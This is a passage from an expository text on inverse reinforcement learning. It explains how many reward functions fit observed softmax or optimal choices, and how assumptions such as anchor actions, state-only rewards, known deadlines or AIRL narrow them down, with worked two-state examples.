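This is the *inverse Bellman operator*. It takes one subtraction for each action in each state, and no repeated backups.

For a given policy π, Q-functions and rewards correspond one to one. The value of a state under that policy, including the entropy bonus, is V(s) = Σ π(a|s) [Q(s,a) − log π(a|s)]. With this V, the formula above gives one reward for each Q-function. The contraction argument for soft backups also applies to a fixed policy, so the backups for each reward converge to a single Q-function. The correspondence also holds when the policy is the softmax of Q and changes with it, in which case V is the soft state value.

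An observer can search over Q-functions instead of rewards without excluding any possible reward. But the person's choices determine Q only up to an unknown additive constant in each state, and each set of constants gives a different reward.

The simplest option in the two-state world is to use the classifier's log-probabilities as scores. These are −0.22 for the common actions (moving in A and staying in B) and −1.61 for the rare ones. The exponentials of the scores sum to 1 in each state, so V = log 1 = 0 in both. With nothing to subtract, the rewards equal the scores. The common actions therefore cost 0.22 and the rare ones cost 1.61, which describes the person who finds it tedious to stay in A and a nuisance to move in B.

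Adding 3.22 to both Q-values in A and 5.99 to both in B leaves every choice probability the same. The inverse Bellman operator then gives a reward of 0 for both actions in A and 2.77 for both in B, the same rewards the forward search found for someone who likes being in B.

Setting V to zero everywhere amounts to assuming that the future never matters. The cost of each action is then the negative logarithm of its probability, regardless of the discount factor or where the action leads.

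A small percentage error in Q can become a large percentage error in the reward recovered from it. If every Q-value is within d of the truth, the state values are too, so the recovered reward is off by at most (1 + γ)d. This is less than twice the error in Q, but rewards can be much smaller than Q-values. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to a value of 100, so a 1% error in Q could produce an error almost twice the size of the reward. When the observer instead computes Q from a reward, an error in the reward can grow by a factor of up to 1/(1 − γ), or 100 in this case, but the observer compares the resulting choices with the recorded ones and can correct the error.

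### Classification followed by regression

In *A Cascaded Supervised Learning Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Klein, Piot and colleagues (2013) infer a reward from behaviour by solving two standard prediction problems. They first train a classifier on the expert's choices and treat its scores as a Q-function. For each recorded step, they subtract γ times the highest score in the next state from the score of the action taken, which gives an estimate of the reward for that step. They then fit a regression to these estimates to predict the reward for every state and action.

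Each recorded step shows only one of the next states that could have followed, so the reading is too high if that state happened to be a poor one and too low if it was a good one. The regression averages out these errors over many steps. The method does not solve the person's planning problem at any point.

The levels, however, now depend on the classifier. The gradient fit described earlier started from scores of zero and ended at 0.69 for "move" in A and −0.69 for "stay". With the same fit in B, the soft state value is V = 0.92 in both states, and the rewards are 0.24 for the common actions and −1.15 for the rare ones. Using log-probabilities as scores gave rewards of −0.22 and −1.61. All the rewards here are higher by the same constant, so nothing important changes. But if the classifier had started from different levels in A and B, the recovered reward would have favoured one of the states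 without any evidence from the person's choices.

### Inverse Action-value Iteration

A method that appears to avoid the problem is Inverse Action-value Iteration, which Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints*, say can recover the true reward exactly. They assume that people choose by softmax, but they use the maximum instead of the soft value in the Bellman equation. For each action, define

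h(s,a) = log π(a|s) − γ E[max Q(s',a')], with the maximum taken over the next actions a'.

Kalweit and colleagues combine the Hotz-Miller differences with the Bellman equation to get one equation for each of the n actions in a state:

r(s,a) = h(s,a) + the average of r(s,b) − h(s,b) over the other n − 1 actions b.

If the states have a natural order that ends in terminal states, the method starts at the terminal states and works backwards. When it reaches a state, it already has the Q-values for every state that can follow, so it solves each state's equations only once. If the states form loops, as in the two-state world, it repeats the calculation until the values converge.

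On a simulated 32-by-32 grid, the method took under two minutes when given the true choice probabilities, while a standard maximum-entropy method took about eight hours. It also reproduced the demonstrator's policy much more closely. A version that learns from individual transitions, without needing transition probabilities, took 21 minutes. With 256 or fewer recorded demonstrations, however, a maximum-entropy method with a neural network did better because it could generalise between similar states.

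The equations do not fully determine the rewards in a state. Let u(a) = r(s,a) − h(s,a). Each equation sets u(a) equal to the average of the other u-values, so the equations all hold only if all the u-values are equal. With two actions, the equations are u(move) = u(stay) and u(stay) = u(move), which are the same. In general, the n equations add up to 0 = 0, so only n − 1 are independent, but there are n unknown rewards. Adding the same number to every reward in the state gives another solution.

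Kalweit and colleagues prove that a solution exists, but not that it is unique. The solution found depends on the numerical solver or the starting values. In the two-state world, a solver that returns the smallest rewards would give 0.69 for the common actions and −0.69 for the rare ones. These rewards would be wrong if the person likes being in B.

The accuracy test on the grid would not have revealed such an error. It measures how much true reward an agent loses by following the policy that the recovered reward implies. Every solution implies the same policy as long as the effects of the actions stay the same, so all of them would get the same score.

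Kalweit and colleagues also show a use of the method where the missing level doesn't matter. They learned from a simulated driver on a highway without a keep-right rule, then added the rule and computed a new policy. The new policy never broke the rule and was only slightly slower than the original driver. The best permitted plan is the same for all the solutions, because forbidding some actions doesn't change where the others lead, and changing a state's level adds the same amount to every plan that starts there.

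### OptV: a model that determines the levels

Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, take the inverse direction in a model where the choices do determine the cost. Their model has no list of actions. If the person does nothing, the world drifts from state s to the next state with known probabilities p(s'|s). The person can replace these with any other probabilities π(s'|s), provided that they don't use moves that the drift rules out. The immediate cost is

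q(s) + Σ π(s'|s) log [π(s'|s) / p(s'|s)], with the sum running over the next states s'.

Here q(s) is the unknown cost of being in state s. The sum is the cost of steering, called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is zero if the person follows the drift and grows as they deviate from it. For example, if the drift is 50/50, steering to 80/20 has a cost of 0.19.

Consider a task without discounting that finishes when the person reaches a terminal state. Much the same calculation as for the entropy bonus gives the best way to steer:

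π(s'|s) = p(s'|s) exp V(s') / Σ p(s''|s) exp V(s''), with the sum running over all the next states s''.

The Bellman equation becomes V(s) = −q(s) + log Σ p(s'|s) exp V(s'). Taking exponentials and writing z(s) for exp V(s) turns it into

z(s) = exp(−q(s)) Σ p(s'|s) z(s').

This equation is linear in z, which gives the model its name. If q is known, one set of linear equations solves the whole planning problem. If V is known instead, rearranging the Bellman equation gives an explicit formula for the cost:

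q(s) = log Σ p(s'|s) exp V(s') − V(s)

Dvijotham and Todorov's algorithm, OptV, fits V directly to the recorded moves. Let a(s) be the number of times the person arrived in state s and b(s) the number of times they left it. Apart from a constant, the negative log-likelihood is

Σ b(s) log Σ p(s'|s) exp V(s') − Σ a(s) V(s), with the outer sums running over all states s.

The expression is convex in V because its first part is a sum of logarithms of summed exponentials, which are convex, and its other part is linear. Any local minimum an optimiser finds is therefore also the global minimum. Evaluating the expression requires only averages over the next states, without solving the planning problem. Once V is fitted, the formula above gives the cost.

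With z as the unknown, the same likelihood is not convex, and Dvijotham and Todorov found that minimising it was slower and sometimes got stuck in a local minimum. The likelihood is convex in q, but minimising it is also slower because every evaluation has to solve the planning problem, as in Rust's nested loop. Dvijotham and Todorov also show that the original maximum-entropy method, which Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008, is the q version with a drift that makes all reachable states equally likely.

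OptV was tested on grids with obstacles, using a simulated demonstrator who chose among ordinary actions and so didn't quite fit the model. All the algorithms received the exact frequencies of the demonstrator's visits. OptV's inferred policy had an expected cost 6% above the optimum on a grid of size 9 and 0.3% above it on a grid of size 40. Fitting the cost directly gave the same answer but took about 20 times longer. Two older algorithms recovered the policy exactly but did not infer a cost.

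In a simulated pendulum task with data limited to 12,000 recorded moves, fitting a separate value for every state gave poor results. Fitting ten smooth functions, whose positions and shapes the algorithm adjusted to the data, recovered the value function quite accurately. Features for values are harder to design than features for costs, since it is easier to say what someone might dislike than how good their long-term prospects are. Dvijotham and Todorov reply that forward methods usually need both kinds of features in large problems, because they must also approximate the values.

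OptV can determine the level of V in each state because it assumes that the control cost is known. This leaves one unknown cost q per state, rather than an unknown reward for every action in every state, so the choices contain enough information to find it. Adding the same constant to V in every state doesn't change q, because the constant cancels in the formula.

With discounting, γV(s') replaces V(s'). The Bellman equation is then no longer linear in z, but the cost still has an explicit formula, and the choices determine it up to one overall constant. Suppose the drift in the two-state world is 50/50 from either state and γ = 0.5. The person ends up in B 80% of the time wherever they start, so 0.5[V(B) − V(A)] = ln 4, and V(B) exceeds V(A) by 2.77. The logarithm in the formula for q is the same for both states, so being in A costs 2.77 more than being in B. The forward search gave the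 same figure when it assumed that only the state matters. If the person is actually indifferent between the states but dislikes staying in A and leaving B, OptV still gives 2.77 and still fits the record perfectly.

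## How many different costs explain the same behaviour?

OptV returns a single answer because it assumes that every unknown cost depends only on the state. Without such an assumption, the observer can add any constant to the Q-values in each state, and the inverse Bellman operator turns each set of constants into a different reward. A theorem describes all of these rewards, two of which have already appeared.

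### The characterisation theorem

Suppose the observer knows the demonstrator's policy π(a|s) exactly and every action has a positive probability. The observer also knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the softmax scale, which is 1. Let v be any function that assigns a number to each state. Then the reward

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s')]

produces exactly the policy π, and every reward that produces π has this form for some v.

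Kang credits the result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it for dynamic discrete choice in 2002. Cao and colleagues proved it for the model with an entropy bonus. The proof is short because the hard part follows from the contraction argument for soft backups.

To see that every v works, try the scores Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s).

1. The probabilities in a state sum to 1, so the logarithm of the summed exponentials of these scores is v(s) + log 1. The state value V(s) is therefore v(s).
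2. A Bellman backup adds γE[v(s')] to the reward above. This cancels the last term and leaves log π(a|s) + v(s), which is the score we started with. The scores therefore solve the soft Bellman equation, and that equation has only one solution.
3. The softmax rule gives each action the probability exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), which is π(a|s).

To see that no other reward works, take any reward r that produces π, and let Q and V solve its soft Bellman equation. The softmax rule gives log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), and the Bellman equation gives Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s')]. Combining them,

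r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s')],

which is the formula in the theorem with V in the place of v.

So the arbitrary function v is the state value itself. Cao and colleagues conclude that the policy gives no direct information about the state values.

### Counting the free numbers

With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The choice probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n free numbers, one v(s) for each state. More data cannot reduce this count, since the theorem already assumes the observer knows the policy exactly.

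Rust's model of bus engines has 90 mileage brackets and two actions, so it has 180 rewards but only 90 independent choice probabilities. Rust could estimate a cost because he assumed a simple formula for it. Without that formula, there would have been 90 degrees of freedom left in the rewards, however many buses he had data on.

One of the n free numbers is unimportant, because adding a constant b to v in every state adds (1 − γ)b to every reward, and this changes no choice as long as the process never ends. So in the two-state world, only the difference between v(B) and v(A) matters.

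### Three costs for one person

The person in the two-state world moves in 80% of visits to A and stays in 80% of visits to B, and γ = 0.5. Here are the costs for three choices of v. For example, when v(A) = 0 and v(B) = 2, the reward for moving in A is ln 0.8 + 0 − 0.5 × 2 = −1.22, so the cost is 1.22. A negative cost means the person enjoys that action.

| v(A), v(B) | Moving in A | Staying in A | Staying in B | Moving in B |
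|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 0, 2 | 1.22 | 1.61 | −0.78 | −0.39 |
| 2, 0 | −1.78 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 2.61 |

The costs for (0, 0) are those of the person who finds it tedious to stay in A and a nuisance to move in B. This person doesn't care which state they are in.

With (0, 2), everything in A is unpleasant and everything in B is pleasant. The person puts up with the move because it takes them to B, and once there they have little reason to leave.

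The costs for (2, 0) would be plausible for a skier if A is the top of a slope and B is the bottom. Skiing down is fun, so its cost is −1.78, and standing at the top is slightly annoying, so it has a small positive cost. Waiting at the bottom also has a small cost, while climbing back up has a cost of 2.61. The skier therefore goes down for fun and stays at the bottom to avoid the climb.

All three people move in 80% of visits to A and stay in 80% of visits to B. Suppose moving from A now leads back to A, as if a lift returned the skier to the top after each run, but the costs of the actions stay the same. Both actions in A then lead back to A, so only the difference between their immediate costs affects the choice.

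| Costs | Staying in A costs more than moving by | Predicted share of "move" in A |
|---|---|---|
| Tedium (0, 0) | 1.39 | 80% |
| Likes B (0, 2) | 0.39 | 60% |
| Skier (2, 0) | 2.39 | 92% |

The person who likes B has lost the main reason to move. The skier now has a free ride back to the top and can either ski or stand around. Someone who moves to avoid tedium behaves as before.

In general, staying in A costs 1.39 − 0.5[v(B) − v(A)] more than moving, and v(B) − v(A) can be any number. If the difference v(B) − v(A) is 2.77, the two actions cost the same and the prediction is 50%. If it is 10, the prediction is 3%. Even perfect knowledge of the old behaviour is consistent with every prediction strictly between 0 and 100%.

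### Quadratic costs

In 1964 Kalman asked about a narrower class of costs, those that are quadratic. Cao and colleagues worked out a soft version of his problem. The state s and the action a are real numbers, the next state depends linearly on both, with random noise, and the reward is quadratic. The demonstrator's action then follows a normal distribution whose mean is linear in the state.

A quadratic reward in s and a has six coefficients, but the observed policy gives only three numbers: the slope and intercept of the mean, and the spread around it. Three coefficients therefore stay free, and only one of them is the harmless constant.

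For example, suppose a driver is at a distance s from the centre of the lane and steers by a, so that the next distance is s + a plus noise. With γ = 0.5, we observe that the driver corrects half the deviation on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Both of these costs produce exactly that behaviour:

0.375 s² + 0.25 a²

0.5 (a + 0.5 s)²

A driver with the cost 0.375 s² + 0.25 a² dislikes being away from the centre and dislikes steering. A driver with the other cost doesn't mind where the car is, but dislikes departing from a habit of correcting half the deviation. If a new car responded twice as strongly to the wheel, the first driver would steer by only 0.39 of the deviation, while the second would still steer by half of it. The habit may seem a less natural motive, but the observer has to judge that from prior beliefs about drivers rather than from the data.

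### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that adding the term v(s) − γE[v(s')] to a reward doesn't change the best behaviour. Adding this term is known in machine learning as *potential shaping*. The researchers were interested in training, where extra rewards for making progress help a program learn faster, but badly chosen ones can teach it to collect those rewards and neglect the task.

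Their result is easy to check by adding up the extra rewards along any sequence of states:

[v(s₀) − γv(s₁)] + γ[v(s₁) − γv(s₂)] + γ²[v(s₂) − γv(s₃)] + …

Each negative term cancels the positive term that follows it, which leaves only v(s₀). Every plan that starts in s₀ gains the same amount, so the best plan stays the best. (Ng, Harada and Russell write the potential with the opposite sign, which makes no difference to the argument.)

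Ng, Harada and Russell prove that, in every environment, shaping leaves the best behaviour unchanged for an agent that always takes the best action. They also prove that any other addition to the reward changes the best behaviour for some transitions and rewards. In a single fixed environment, however, other changes to the reward can also leave the best behaviour unchanged, so shaping doesn't account for all the rewards that fit an always-optimal agent, as Cao and colleagues point out. The characterisation theorem gives the complete list of rewards that fit a softmax demonstrator in one fixed environment.

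The skier's costs differ from the tedium costs only by shaping, yet they lead to a different prediction once the world changes. This is consistent with a guarantee for every environment because Ng, Harada and Russell's extra reward depends on the state the agent actually reaches. The costs in the table depend only on the state and the action, so they have the old destinations built in. For the person who likes B, the cost of moving in A includes a term that adds γv(B) = 1 for arriving in B. When moving leads back to A, the person no longer arrives in B, but the table still includes that term. Recomputing it for the new destination would bring all three predictions back to 80%.

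That recomputation would be correct only if the charge were an artefact of shaping. If the person finds the move itself costly, the charge should stay. We cannot tell which is true from the person's choices in the old world.

### A demonstrator who always takes the best action

Softmax choices reveal how far apart the actions' scores are in each state. If the demonstrator always takes the best action, the observer learns only that that action's score is at least as high as the others, which gives the observer inequalities instead of equations.

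Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe exactly which rewards fit. They assume that the demonstrator takes every action that ties for best at least some of the time. A reward then fits the behaviour if and only if we can write it as

r(s,a) = v(s) − γ E[v(s')] − d(s,a)

for some function v, where d(s,a) is zero for the actions the demonstrator takes and positive for all the others. The proof follows the same lines as before. With this reward, v satisfies the ordinary Bellman equation, and d(s,a) is the amount by which an action falls short of the best one.

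The softmax theorem has log π(a|s) in place of −d(s,a), and the observer can estimate log π(a|s) from choice frequencies. Here the observer knows only that each shortfall is positive. If someone moves on every visit to A, staying might be worse by 0.01 or by a million. The n values of v are still free, and the n(k − 1) differences that a softmax demonstrator would have revealed are now bounded on only one side.

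Without the assumption about ties, even more costs explain the same behaviour. Ng and Russell observed in 2000 that any constant reward, such as zero everywhere, fits any behaviour, because every action is then equally good and the demonstrator may choose among them in any way. The assumption rules this out, because it requires a person with constant costs to take every action sometimes.

Real people may stick to one of several equally good options. Skalse and colleagues consider this a mild problem if the aim is to find a good policy. Under the inferred reward, the neglected options will wrongly look worse, but a bad option won't look best.

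Under the softmax model, we can rule out a constant cost without assuming anything about ties, because such a cost would make the person move in 50% of visits to A instead of 80%.

### Which uses of the inferred cost are safe?

An observer doesn't always need to identify the true cost function. Skalse and colleagues call an ambiguity harmless for a given purpose if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same answer. Someone who wants a robot to do a job well in the same setting where it watched an expert can tolerate more ambiguity than someone who wants to know what the expert cares about.

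*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extends this work to more uses. The table gives the answers for a demonstrator who follows the assumed model exactly and whose policy the observer knows perfectly. As before, the always-best demonstrator sometimes takes each of the best actions.

| Purpose | Softmax demonstrator | Always-best demonstrator |
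|---|---|---|
| Find the best policy in the same world | Safe | Safe |
| Rank all policies in the same world | Safe | Not safe |
| Predict the effect of a known fee on an action | Safe | Not safe |
| Find the best policy after the effects of actions change | Not safe | Not safe |
| Find the best policy for a different discount factor | Not safe | Not safe |
| Say how much the person dislikes an action or a state | Not safe | Not safe |

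#### Ranking policies

Ranking matters because learning programs often fail to find the best policy. When they fail, the reward should at least rank a decent policy above a terrible one.

Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards which depend only on the state and the action rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number. Shaping adds the same amount to the value of every policy that starts from a given state, and multiplication scales the differences between policies' values by the same factor. The rewards that fit a softmax demonstrator differ only by shaping, so they all rank policies in the same order, including policies that the demonstrator would never follow.

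The cost functions that explain a person's optimal behaviour do not all rank policies the same way, except in the trivial case of one state and two actions. Suppose a person always moves in state A and always stays in state B, and both of these actions are free. Staying in A might cost 1 and moving in B 10, or staying in A might cost 10 and moving in B 1. Starting from A with a discount factor of 0.5, a policy of always staying has a total cost of 2 under the first cost function, and a policy of always moving has a total cost of 6.67. Under the second, the totals are 20 and 0.67. Both cost functions fit the person's behaviour equally well, but they rank the two policies in opposite orders.

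#### Fees and subsidies

Suppose an action gains a fee but its effects stay the same. With a softmax demonstrator, the rewards that fitted the old behaviour differ only by shaping. Subtracting the same fee from each reward preserves those differences, so the new rewards all still produce the same policy.

In the two-state world with its original transitions, a fee of 0.5 for staying in A raises the predicted share of "move" from 80% to 87%. The prediction is the same whether the observer uses the tedium costs, the costs for someone who likes B or the skier's costs. The three would also give the same prediction as each other if an action were forbidden, as one was in the keep-right experiment of Kalweit and colleagues. The observer has to express a fee in the units of the reward, which requires knowing something about what money is worth to the person.

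If the demonstrator always chooses the best action, even the direction of their response to a change in costs can be hard to predict. A fee on the preferred action changes their choice only if it exceeds the amount by which the alternative is worse, and that amount is unknown.

#### Changing what the actions do

The three predictions for the altered two-state world already show that changing the transitions can be harmful. The general results are more extreme because they allow the reward to depend on the next state as well as the current state and action.

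Suppose the ring road is clear half the time and jammed the other half, and the average reward for taking it is 1. A driver's choices depend only on this average, so we can't tell from them whether both outcomes are worth 1, or a clear run is worth −54 and a jam 56. Skalse and colleagues call a change that preserves the average *S'-redistribution*, where S' stands for the next state. They prove that, for a softmax demonstrator, S'-redistribution and potential shaping together account for all the ambiguity in rewards that depend on the next state.

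Redistribution is harmless as long as the chance of a clear run stays the same. If roadworks elsewhere raise that chance to 60%, the driver who values both outcomes at 1 still expects a reward of 1, but the other driver expects −10. With other pairs of values, the new expected reward could be any number. Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds for every action whose transition probabilities change, however small the change.

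Skalse and Abate measure the resulting error as a distance between rewards, from 0 for rewards that rank all policies alike to 1 for rewards that rank them in opposite orders. They show that for any behaviour of a softmax or optimal demonstrator, and any change in the transitions, even in a single state, some pairs of rewards that fit the behaviour have a distance of 1, or arbitrarily close to 1, under the new transitions.

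This worst case requires allowing for drivers who hate clear roads and love traffic jams, and a small change in the transitions does serious damage only if the rewards are very large. An observer who could rule out such preferences would get a much better guarantee.

Skalse and colleagues note that if the reward depends only on the state and the action, redistribution disappears and only shaping remains. Small changes then do less harm for moderate values of v. If moving from A now fails 10% of the time and leaves the person in A, the costs for someone who likes B predict a move in 79% of visits, the tedium costs 80% and the skier's costs 81%. These predictions are much closer together than the 60%, 80% and 92% for a move that always leads back to A. The gap would widen again if v(A) and v(B) were further apart, and the choices don't limit how far apart they are.

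#### Changing the discount factor

The shaping term contains γ, so it cancels only for the discount factor the person used. Skalse and Abate prove that a reward inferred with one discount factor can give the wrong policy for another if actions affect what happens next. As with the transitions, the worst-case error is as large as the scale allows, even when the two discount factors are almost equal.

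Suppose the person in the original two-state world becomes more patient, so that γ rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Under the tedium costs, they would still move in 80% of visits to A. Someone who likes B would move in 90%, because their future time there counts for more. The skier would move in only 64%, because the climb back and the wait at the bottom count for more. Someone who observed the person at both levels of patience could therefore begin to tell these motives apart.

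## What further information singles out one cost?

A person's choices in one world leave one number unknown for each state, its value V(s). To single out a cost, an observer needs information that determines these values up to a constant, which never affects a choice. This can be an assumption about the reward, such as that one action is always worth zero, or a record of the same person choosing in different circumstances. Researchers call a reward *identifiable* if unlimited data would determine it uniquely under the stated assumptions, usually ignoring a constant added to every reward.

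### An anchor action

Economists usually assume that they know the reward of one action in every state. This *anchor action*, written a₀, is often something like buying nothing or leaving the market, with a reward of zero. Kang presents Magnac and Thesmar's proof that an anchor determines every other reward.

1. The softmax rule gives Q(s,a₀) = V(s) + log π(a₀|s).
2. The anchor's reward is zero, so the Bellman equation gives Q(s,a₀) = γ E[V(s')], where s' is the state that follows the anchor action.
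3. Setting the two expressions equal gives V(s) = −log π(a₀|s) + γ E[V(s')].

The last equation is linear, and V is its only unknown. It has the form of a Bellman equation for someone who always takes the anchor action and receives −log π(a₀|s) at each step. The contraction argument for soft backups applies here too, so the equation has exactly one solution. The softmax rule then gives Q(s,a) = V(s) + log π(a|s) for every action, and applying the inverse Bellman operator to Q gives the rewards.

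In the two-state world, suppose staying has a reward of 0 in both states. Staying in A leads back to A, so V(A) = −ln 0.2 + 0.5 V(A), which gives V(A) = 3.22. Similarly, V(B) = −ln 0.8 + 0.5 V(B), which gives V(B) = 0.45. The reward for moving from A to B is then ln 0.8 + 3.22 − 0.5 × 0.45 = 2.77, and the reward for moving back is −2.77. This person resembles the skier, who enjoys the trip down and dislikes the climb.

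In Rust's model of bus engines, replacement is a natural anchor because he assumed that it costs the same at every mileage. Replacement also resets the mileage, so the expected future value after it is the same for every bus. The equation for V then reduces to V(x) = constant − log π(replace|x). If Zurcher were 100 times as likely to replace a worn engine as a new one, the bus with the worn engine would be worth ln 100 ≈ 4.6 units less to him.

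An action that people almost never take makes a poor anchor, even if its reward is obvious. Rust's records contain no replacements at low mileages, so the logarithm of the replacement probability there has to come from a formula for the cost rather than from counting. Kang's proof likewise requires the anchor's probability to stay above some positive minimum in every state.

### Is the anchor only a convention?

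Kang calls the anchor assumption "a *normalization*, not a restriction". This is true in that the assumption doesn't limit which behaviour the model can represent. Every softmax policy has exactly one reward that makes the anchor worth zero, so choices observed in one world can't disprove the assumption. The recovered reward also correctly predicts anything that shaping doesn't affect, such as how the person would respond to a known fee.

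For other questions, the choice of anchor matters. The table gives the rewards in the two-state world under three anchors, and how often each predicts the person would choose "move" in A if they stopped caring about the future (γ = 0).

| Assumed to be zero in both states | Moving in A | Staying in A | Staying in B | Moving in B | Share of "move" in A if γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for staying | 2.77 | 0 | 0 | −2.77 | 94% |
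| Reward for moving | 0 | −0.92 | 0.92 | 0 | 72% |
| Average reward of the two actions | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 80% |

All three sets of rewards reproduce the original 80% figures. A convention about units couldn't change a forecast this way, so the anchor is a claim about the person, namely that the anchor's reward is the same in every state. Setting that reward too high or too low by the same amount everywhere only adds a constant to all the rewards.

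For a shopper deciding whether to buy coffee, buying nothing is worse when the cupboard is empty than the day after buying some. If we set the reward for buying nothing to zero in both cases, the inferred reward for buying would include the unpleasantness of running out.

Small errors in the assumed rewards can also grow. Suppose that γ = 0.99 and staying in B is worth 0.1 instead of the assumed 0. Someone who stays in B forever collects 0.1 at every step, which adds up to 10 after discounting. The calculation leaves this out of V(B), so the recovered rewards for moving into and out of B are wrong by about 10.

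### A cost that depends only on the state

An observer may instead assume that the person cares which state they are in but not which action they take there. Every action in a state then has the same immediate reward, which cancels when we compare two actions a and b:

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = γ (E[V(s') after a] − E[V(s') after b])

In state A, the gap of 1.39 must equal 0.5 [V(B) − V(A)], so each step in B is again worth 2.77 more than each step in A. With γ = 0, the person would have no reason to prefer either action, so they would move from A 50% of the time, compared with 94% if staying were the anchor.

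Unlike an anchor, this assumption can conflict with the record. In B, staying must also beat moving by 0.5 [V(B) − V(A)], so the person has to stay in B exactly as often as they move from A. If they had stayed in only 60% of visits to B, no state-only reward would have fitted. The 80% figures meet this condition, but a perfect fit doesn't prove that the assumption is right, as with OptV. Cao and colleagues suggest that the observer could take the least-squares solution if no state-only reward fits exactly. By that measure, this solution makes the reward depend on the action as little as possible.

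Cao and colleagues prove that the assumption gives a single answer only if the transitions rule out any non-constant function of the state whose expected next value is the same for every action. If such a function existed, an observer could add it to V without changing any choice probability.

Identifiability is simpler to check when the transitions are deterministic. Two states are linked if the person can reach either one from the same starting state by choosing different actions. A state-only reward is identifiable if and only if chains of links connect all the states. The two-state world meets this condition because someone in A can choose to stay in A or move to B.

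Behaviour cannot single out one reward function in a world that alternates strictly between day and night. The person never chooses between a day state and a night state, because every action leads from day to night or from night to day. We could therefore add c to the reward in every day state and subtract c/γ in every night state without changing the person's behaviour.

Random transitions can cause a more severe failure. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) describes a world where every action leads to every state with equal probability. Even if one state is worth 10 more than the others, the person can't make reaching it more likely, so they choose at random. A person who values all states equally would do the same. Cao and colleagues show that the test for links still works if each state has at least as many actions as possible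 next states, and the actions' transition probabilities are linearly independent.

### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL, uses the state-only assumption in problems too large for solving equations state by state. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it to recover rewards that still work after the transitions change. It trains a policy together with a classifier that tries to distinguish the person's transitions from the policy's. The classifier gives the probability that a transition came from the person as

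D(s,a,s') = exp f(s,a,s') / [exp f(s,a,s') + π(a|s)], with f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

Here π is the current policy, g is meant to become the reward, and h is meant to absorb any shaping. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its transitions.
2. Adjust g and h so that the classifier gives high probabilities to the person's transitions and low ones to the policy's.
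3. Improve the policy using the reward log D − log(1 − D), which equals f(s,a,s') − log π(a|s).

If training succeeds completely, the policy matches the person's and the classifier can do no better than D = 1/2. This requires exp f to equal π(a|s), so

log π(a|s) = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

Solving this for g gives the formula in the characterisation theorem, with h in place of v. If g could depend on the action, any h would work, and AIRL would return an arbitrary member of the family. Restricting g to depend only on the state can make the answer unique.

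Kang proves that it does so in a deterministic world where links connect all the states and each state can follow some other state or itself. Let Δ(s) be the difference between h(s) and the true V(s). Both the fitted and the true functions satisfy the equation above, so g(s) − r(s) = Δ(s) − γΔ(s') for every action. Since g(s) − r(s) doesn't depend on the action, Δ is the same in every state that can follow s. Because links connect all the states, Δ is the same everywhere, so g differs from the true reward only by a constant.

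With random transitions, perfect training may be impossible. If moving from A sometimes leads to B and sometimes back to A, f generally takes a different value for each outcome, so it can't always match log π(a|s), which has only one value. Kang notes that a later variant by Zhan, Wu and colleagues removes this mismatch by replacing h(s') with an estimate of its average. The transitions must still satisfy Cao and colleagues' condition for there to be a single answer.

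Fu and colleagues report that they recovered the true reward in small, randomly generated worlds with 16 states and four actions, where the reward was 1 for any action in one particular state. They also learned rewards in one simulated environment and used them to train policies in another with substantially different dynamics. AIRL's state-only rewards produced optimal or near-optimal behaviour there, while methods that ignored shaping failed. On tasks where the dynamics stayed the same, AIRL performed about as well as a method that only imitates behaviour. The transfer results support AIRL when the state-only assumption is suitable, but they don't establish whether a real driver dislikes being on a hill or dislikes changing gear.

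### Choices before a known end

People's choices often change as a deadline approaches, even if their rewards don't. Suppose the person in the two-state world knows which decision will be their last and doesn't care about anything after it. Their last choice depends only on the immediate reward, as if γ were 0. They move from A with probability 94% if staying has a reward of 0 in both states, and 50% if the reward depends only on the state.

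The choice just before the last one also depends on the value of the state that follows. Both people would move from A 80% of the time at this step and at every earlier one. From the last decision, we can infer the difference between the immediate rewards in each state. Subtracting this difference from the score gap at the previous decision gives us how the values of A and B compare, leaving only the overall constant unknown.

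Kim and colleagues analyse this kind of problem for rewards that may depend on both the state and the action. They assume deterministic transitions, a fixed starting state and a fixed number of decisions. In their version of the maximum-entropy model, the probability of a sequence of choices is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so the relative frequencies of two sequences determine the difference between their total rewards. These totals can be divided into rewards for individual actions only if the possible sequences visit the states and actions in sufficiently different combinations.

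Cao and colleagues extend the result to random transitions and a known final reward. For deterministic transitions, they show that d + 1 decisions are enough if the person can stay in the starting state and reach every other state within d moves. In the two-state world d = 1, so two decisions are enough, as in the calculation above.

The observer needs to see the same countdown many times, because the policy can differ at every step. They must also know what the person cares about at the end. For example, a tourist's last choice of the day may look like a preference for a particular street when they only want to finish near the hotel. The reward must also stay the same throughout, which it would not for someone who gets tired or more anxious as the deadline approaches.

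### Two discount factors or two environments

A known end works because it changes how much the future counts while leaving the reward alone. More generally, the observer can compare choices under two discount factors or two sets of transition probabilities. Write π₁ and V₁ for the policy and state values in one setting, and π₂ and V₂ for those in the other. The reward is the same in both, so for every state and action

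log π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[V₁(s')] = log π₂(a|s) + V₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[V₂(s')].

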